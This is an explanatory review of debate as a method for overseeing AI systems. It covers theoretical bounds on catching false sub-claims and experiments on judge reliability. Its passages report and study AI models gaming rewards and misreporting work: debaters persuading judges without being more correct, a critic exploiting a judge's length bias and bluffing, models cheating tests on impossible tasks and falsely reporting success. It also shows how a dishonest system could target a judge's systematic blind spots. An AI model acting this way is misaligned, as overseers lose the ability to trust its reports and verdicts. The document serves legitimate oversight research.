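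The main guarantee assumes that training leads Alice to the best strategy she can find, given that Bob will respond to it as well as he can (a Stackelberg equilibrium). She then answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, provided that she knows the answers to the sub-claims and has stable arguments on nearly all questions. With ε at 1%, she is right more than 95% of the time, but if ρ is 4 and there are three levels of sub-claims, each requirement may fail on at most about one question in 25,600. Each step must also have few sub-claims, because the bound on Bob's computing grows exponentially with their number.

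The 95% is an average over the questions used in training. The remaining 5% could all concern one subject, and someone who wanted a false answer could look for one of those questions. The judge in this theorem also makes no errors, because the judge's one fixed answer to each question counts as the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues name systematic errors by human judges as a problem for future protocols.

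### How well a false sub-claim can hide

Li and colleagues replaced the average with a guarantee for each question. In their protocol, Alice splits a claim into sub-claims and answers each one, and a fixed rule such as a majority vote combines her answers. Bob can either show that the conclusion depends too heavily on a few answers, in which case Alice loses at once, or pick a sub-claim at random for the next round. After the last round, the judge answers the remaining sub-claim, and Alice wins if she gave the same answer.

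In the example of the published papers, suppose Alice says that two thirds of them support the claim. If the claim is false, at least one sixth of all papers don't support it although she says they do. Bob picks at random among the two thirds she counts in favour, so he finds one of these papers with a probability of at least

(1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4.

If Alice instead says that 50 out of 99 papers are in favour, she may need only one false answer. Bob then has only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it, and he would have to check all 50 to be certain.

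#### Fractional block sensitivity

Fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, extends this calculation to rules other than majority votes. A set of Alice's answers is a sensitive block if reversing all of them at once would change the conclusion. If every sub-claim has a weight of zero or more, and the weights in each sensitive block add up to at least 1, then ρ is the smallest possible total of all the weights.

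Bob also uses these weights to choose a sub-claim, picking each with a probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false answers form a sensitive block, because correcting them would change the conclusion. The weights in that block add up to at least 1, so Bob picks a false answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ. He doesn't need to know which answers are false, so Alice gains nothing by hiding them among sub-claims that nobody can check quickly.

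With 99 papers, the weight is spread evenly over those that Alice counts in favour:

| Papers Alice counts in favour | False answers needed to create a false majority | ρ | Chance of picking a false answer | Chance over three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% | 1 in 125,000 |
| 58 | 9 | 6.4 | 16% | 1 in 268 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% | 1 in 59 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% | 1 in 8 |

The last column assumes that every sub-claim splits the same way as the original claim. If Alice must keep the sensitivity at ρ or below in each of d rounds, a single debate catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, this bound is 1 in 64, and 293 debates are enough to catch her with 99% probability. Checking everything would take 99³ = 970,299 judgments.

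If a conclusion requires all its sub-claims to be true, ρ equals the number of sub-claims. A proof with 99 essential steps is therefore as hard to check as a 99-step proof can be, and Bob's random choice doesn't make that easier.

#### Why no protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues also proved a lower bound. They gave the judge the whole tree of sub-claims and an honest Bob to help, and assumed that all the final questions are different and that the only way to learn the judge's answers is to ask. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, being right with probability 1 − η then takes at least

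(1 − 2η)ρ^d

answers. With ρ = 4, three rounds and an error rate of 10%, that is 52 answers.

The proof works much like the Responder's strategy in the Rényi–Ulam game. For any way of choosing m questions, reversing all of the final answers in some set would change the result, yet the chance of asking about any of them is at most m/ρ^d. An opponent can reverse those answers. A better protocol would need to use information about how the judge's answers fit together, and Li and colleagues doubt that the known methods for this would work for human judgment.

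In this protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy, the best choice for each debater whatever the other does. An honest Alice always wins if she has an argument with low enough sensitivity and can answer its sub-claims. If Alice's answer is false, Bob only has to follow the sampling rule. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, Bob's best estimates depend on how Alice plays, which makes the result harder to reach in training.

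#### If the judge is wrong as well

In this analysis, only Alice gives false answers. The judge's answer to the last sub-claim is assumed to be correct, and low sensitivity doesn't help if that answer is wrong. Suppose 49 of the 99 papers are in favour and Alice says 66. Bob has a 26% chance of picking one of the 17 papers she has misdescribed. But if the judge misreads the same 17 papers, the judge agrees with Alice every time, and she never loses.

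Adding rounds lowers the share of final answers that must be wrong for Alice to reverse the result. Suppose every true claim has 66 true sub-claims out of 99 and every false one has 33. With one round, Alice needs errors on 17 of the 99 final answers, or 17%. With two rounds, she needs to reverse only 17 sub-claims, each of which takes 17 errors, so the total is 17² errors out of 99² answers, or 2.9%. With three rounds, she needs 4,913 out of 970,299, or 0.5%.

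Independent random errors are again less of a problem, because the judge can answer the last question several times.

### Surviving a fraction of changed answers

The condition closest to a limit on adversarial lies comes from a protocol by Chen and colleagues that has no second debater. A single AI system, the prover, tries to convince a verifier who can ask the judge a few questions. The computation must be ε-robust, as defined in the previous section, for every possible input. If it uses ℓ answers from the judge, an opponent may therefore change up to εℓ of them.

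When later questions depend on earlier answers, the definition applies level by level. An opponent changes some of the first answers, and the resulting answers determine the next questions. The opponent may then change some of the judge's true answers to those questions too. Only the answers that the opponent changes count towards εℓ, even if one early change leads to completely different questions later.

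Like the limit on the total number of lies in the Rényi–Ulam game, this condition restricts how many answers an opponent may change but not which ones. It must hold for every input, so a majority vote on 99 papers fails if any claim the system might have to assess splits 50–49, even if the claim at hand has a clear majority.

#### Fixing the answers before the check

The simplest version of the protocol uses cryptography. The prover writes down all ℓ questions and answers and sends the verifier a short code computed from the list, which makes it practically impossible to alter an entry later. The prover then shows, without sending the whole list, that the computation gives the claimed result with these answers. The verifier selects entries at random, and the judge answers those questions.

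If more than a fraction ε of the entries are false, a number of random checks proportional to 1/ε will probably find a false one. Fewer false entries can't change the result, because the computation is robust. With ε at 1%, 300 random checks fail to catch a list with too many false entries less than 5% of the time, whether it has ten thousand entries or ten million. The prover has to place its lies before learning which questions the judge will answer, whereas the Responder hears each question before deciding whether to lie.

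Another version by Chen and colleagues works even against a prover with unlimited computing power. If no question depends on an earlier answer, reducing the risk of accepting a false result to 2^−σ takes a number of answers proportional to σ/ε. Otherwise, the number of answers also grows with the number of levels.

A protocol with a single prover must restrict the computation or the judge in some way. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such protocol works for every computation that consults an oracle. If the result depends on each of a million unpredictable oracle answers, the verifier has to check them all.

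Li and colleagues relate the two measures of sensitivity by showing that ε-robustness keeps ρ below a constant multiple of 1/ε. Their weights can make the check more efficient by concentrating it on the answers that matter. If 66 of 99 papers are claimed to be in favour and 17 of those claims are false, checking one paper at random from all 99 finds a false claim 17% of the time, compared with 26% when the paper is drawn from the 66.

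Chen and colleagues also found a protocol that needs only one answer from the oracle and does not require robustness, provided the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a small share of points, so checking a single random point is likely to expose false answers. A database can be put into this form. The protocol still requires the oracle's one answer to be right.

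#### Leaving room for the judge's errors

In the robustness theorems, the prover changes some answers, and the verifier trusts the judge's answers in the random checks. But enough robustness can cover the judge's errors too. Suppose the questions are fixed in advance, and the result would survive changes to a fraction 2ε of the correct answers. If the judge is wrong about at most a fraction ε of them, the judge's answers still give the right result, and that result survives changes to another fraction ε. The protocol therefore works with this judge, wherever the errors are.

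This is the same division as in Irving's proposal, where the majority of 66 papers could withstand eight errors by the judge and another eight answers that Bob overruled. Here the second half covers the prover's lies.

The argument allows adversarial errors, but it requires a limit on the judge's errors within the computation at hand, not just across all questions. In Chen and colleagues' protocol, the computation is fixed before the proof begins, so the prover can't steer it towards questions that the judge gets wrong. Li and colleagues' protocol also works for arguments that Alice develops during the debate, so it can handle problems that nobody has written a procedure for in advance. But Alice then writes the sub-claims herself, so she can again target the judge's errors.

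## Do debaters find and use the judge's errors in practice?

Debaters can learn to exploit a judge's systematic errors but not its random ones, so training experiments with language models can help show which kind a judge makes. The judge should become less reliable during training if its errors are systematic, and stay equally reliable if they are random.

### Training against a fixed judge

The most direct evidence comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The Google DeepMind team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems, with a weaker model's verdicts as the main reward. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed the same throughout and could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. The team used the true answers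 only to measure the results.

In the baseline, Alice writes a solution and the judge decides whether her final answer is right. In the debate version, Bob criticises the solution before the judge decides. Alice and Bob are the same model with different prompts. The judge votes eight times on each solution. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest.

Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. This is reward hacking, where a model earns more reward without doing the task better. Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability by a correlation between its verdicts and the truth, which is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts are no better than guesses. This correlation fell steadily without Bob but remained stable for much longer with him.

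| Reward during training | Peak accuracy on new problems | Reliability of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge sees only Alice's solution | 72.6% | falls steadily |
| Judge also sees Bob's critique | 74.7% | stable for much longer |
| True answers | 77.3% | (no judge) |

The two-point difference between the peaks is small. The researchers care more about what happens after the peaks, because without true answers nobody would know to stop training a model at its peak when using the baseline method.

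Kenton and colleagues' results fit systematic errors better than random ones, though they didn't set out to separate the two. The judge got worse even though eight votes average out much of the random variation in its verdicts. The transcripts also show that Alice came to rely on ways of presenting an answer that persuaded the judge without making the answer more correct. One such tactic appeared in about 90% of her solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%.

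Training on only a fifth of the problems made the model do much worse on new ones when true answers provided the reward, but the drop was much smaller when the judge provided it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's exploitable errors may be similar across all questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a debater can bring about the same error on almost any question, and may not need to steer towards one particular mistake, such as the judge treating 91 as prime.

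#### What happens without word limits

Bob can exploit the judge too. In preliminary runs with no length limit on critiques, Bob wrote longer and longer ones, and the judge's bias towards long texts soon let him win on almost every problem. The judge must therefore have been rejecting many correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues think exploiting the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training unless the rules restrict the debaters.

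Kenton and colleagues tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them. All three kept training stable and led to similar peak accuracy, although at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. A limit may leave Bob too little room to explain a subtle error, even when a fuller explanation would help the judge. They describe this drawback but don't measure it.

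The limits didn't make Bob honest. One version of his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training he rarely did, because he got more reward by attacking them. Against a weaker judge, which had no hidden reasoning and fewer than fifty words for its verdict, Bob relied mostly on bluffs. When Alice could reply to the critique, her accuracy with this judge nearly matched her accuracy with the standard judge and no reply.

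In a separate test, the researchers used the true answers to train Bob. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but improved only slowly at convincing the judge of the truth. An honest debater that can tell the judge is wrong may therefore still be unable to correct the error.

#### Choosing the answers a judge likes best

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied the same pressure in 2026 without training a model. The researchers generated 50 solutions to each question with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and favoured those that a weaker judge rated highest. On ten programming problems, stronger selection raised the share of solutions the judge accepted but lowered the share that were correct. Adding a critique removed this effect. On a set of abstract puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic, so optimising against a weak judge doesn't always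 favour its errors.

Also selecting the most persuasive critiques made no clear difference to accuracy, but the main experiment had only 28 questions, too few to detect a small effect. The method treats each question separately, so it can't reveal a tactic that a debater learns on one question and reuses on others.

### Debaters who haven't trained to win

A critic can help a judge when nobody has trained the debaters to exploit the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was right. The researchers compared this with a judge that heard only the proposer. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies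 correct and incorrect answers.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | logic | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | logic | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 points (not significant) |

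In the three pairings where the critic helped, the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while its rate of rejecting right answers hardly changed. There, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims itself. In the other two pairings, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge often just summarised what it had been told. In the transcripts the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one.

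Where the critic helped, the judges' scores were within three points of the critic's own. This suggests they largely adopted the critic's assessment, including its mistakes. These critics were free to agree with the proposer and weren't trained to win, so their mistakes weren't aimed at the judge. The experiment shows that debate can reduce a judge's ordinary errors, but it doesn't test errors that a debater targets.

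### Human judges and their prior beliefs

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgments from people and more than 75,000 from language models. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. In each condition, about half the judges started with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one.

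People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single adviser argued for one answer, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). Among language models without an assigned belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, just short of statistical significance.

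The researchers also gave some models a general belief in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy as a judge rose from 91% to 93% when the belief was correct and fell from 13% to 8% when it was false. The same debates thus pushed judges further towards what they already believed, which random errors wouldn't explain. Part of the effect may come from the prompt, though, which told judges to answer from the assigned perspective. Other models resisted false beliefs better. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy, for example, rose from 4% to 20%.

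In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied the belief, likely common among judges of AI systems, that the system is usually right. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, each with two possible answers. The participants saw GPT-4's answer, knew that such answers were correct most of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received research suggestions from GPT-4.

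GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%. Participants were right 73% of the time with the suggestions and 74% without them. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after their research, though by less when the answer was wrong. Many said they had found nothing that contradicted the model and took this as support for its answer.

A judge who always accepts GPT-4's answer would be wrong on exactly the 12 questions that GPT-4 gets wrong, an overall error rate of 25%, and would never catch a mistake. A dishonest system could decide where this judge errs by choosing which answers to falsify. This goes beyond what Recchia and colleagues measured, since their participants didn't always defer and GPT-4 wasn't trying to deceive them.

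The main experiment also had no opponent to point out GPT-4's mistakes. In a preliminary experiment with 192 participants and an older model, some participants saw a short argument for each answer. They answered correctly 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the other participants and 75% for the model alone. Recchia and colleagues didn't test longer debates.

### Do several judges make fewer errors?

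As with repeated questions, a panel of judges helps only if its members make different mistakes. If nine judges are each wrong 20% of the time, their majority is wrong 2% of the time when their errors are independent, but 20% of the time when they all misjudge the same questions.

Language models seem to be much closer to the second case. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, reports that nine leading models used as judges together carry only about two effective votes. Taken literally, this would make the panel no better than one judge, because a verdict from two votes, with ties broken by a coin toss, is correct as often as a single vote.

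In Carro and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of human panels rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it under simple voting, and from 46% to 65% when votes were weighted by confidence. Panels of language models showed no significant gain under any voting method, and panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three.

Discussion among seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 changed accuracy from 51% to 48%, which was not significant. Among seven judges drawn from different models, it raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. The difference may come from how the judges responded to being outvoted:

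| Panel of seven judges | Outvoted judges who gave up a correct answer | Outvoted judges who gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Different models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

The mixed panels also had different personas, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the choice of models made the difference. The researchers had planted the false beliefs, so the panels shared some errors by design. The debaters defended assigned claims and hadn't trained against these panels, so Carro and colleagues regard their results as evidence about average cases, not the worst case. A debater who could choose the claims might look for ones that most of the panel gets wrong.

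### How optimisation concentrates mistakes

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that something similar could happen when AI systems do safety research, even if they have no intention to deceive. People make systematic errors when they judge some research tasks. When developers train a system on human approval, it learns to avoid the mistakes reviewers notice and reject, but not the ones they miss. A later check by people with the same blind spots won't find those mistakes either.

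Suppose a system makes 100 obvious mistakes, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 100 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. After one round of review, 10 obvious and 90 subtle mistakes remain. If a second round catches the same proportions, 1 obvious and 81 subtle mistakes are left. The total has fallen from 200 to 82, but almost all the remaining mistakes are the kind reviewers usually miss.

The paper's evidence is mostly examples, including false but convincing mathematical proofs and overstated claims about unfinished work. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These examples show that models can produce misleading work, especially on hard tasks, but not that training concentrates errors where reviewers miss them. The paper also notes that many such errors are still fairly easy to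 catch. It proposes an experiment in which one team hides errors in a collection of research papers and another team looks for them.

Gupta and Joshi cite a more direct measurement, in which one automatic judge rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. This supports the idea that better models' mistakes are harder to catch, but it doesn't show that the stronger model had learned to target this judge. Kenton and colleagues' baseline provides better evidence of targeting, because the judge became less reliable. However, that experiment used maths problems and an AI judge, so it is an inference that human reviewers of safety research would be misled in the same way.

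### Comparing random and targeted errors at equal rates

The game suggests a simple experiment that compares debate results under two judges with the same error rate, where debaters can influence the errors of only one. None of the debate experiments above made this comparison, and apparently no other debate study has. The closest evidence comes from training a single model with a faulty automatic checker.

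When such a checker makes random errors, theory predicts a limit that is familiar from the game. Gupta and Joshi explain that the speed of learning is proportional to

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected).

If both shares are p, then J is 1 − 2p, so the model can learn as long as p is below one half. In one reviewed experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of maths questions, and the model still reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were reversed. At 50%, it learned nothing. But a different model collapsed at 30%, so keeping p below one half doesn't guarantee that a model will learn.

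*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compared several kinds of error at a fixed rate of 10%. Errors that affected a whole group of answers did less harm than errors on individual answers, although most comparisons rested on only one or two training runs. All the errors were random, so the comparison doesn't include errors that the model could learn to trigger.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, did include such errors. They trained small models on arithmetic problems and planted faults in a checker that was otherwise always right. Some faults reversed a fixed share of verdicts at random. Others made the checker accept any answer that contained a certain word, or any wrong answer close enough to the true value.

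Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly affected the final accuracy. Systematically rejecting right answers in a certain format also only delayed learning, because the model came to avoid that format. Systematically accepting wrong answers did far more damage. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the model reached 85.6% accuracy with a perfect checker, 64.3% when one particular word guaranteed acceptance, and 0.6% when a different word did. Egashira and colleagues found that training could collapse even if the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start. In one comparison, the fault with the higher error rate did less harm.

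These results support the idea that the pattern of errors can matter more than their rate, but they don't compare random and systematic errors at equal rates. The rate of random errors stays fixed throughout training, while the rate of systematic errors changes as the model learns. For example, a checker that accepted answers close to the true value was accepting nearly all wrong answers by about the fiftieth training step. To keep the rates equal, researchers would have to record the rate of systematic errors at each step and apply random errors at the same rate in a second run.
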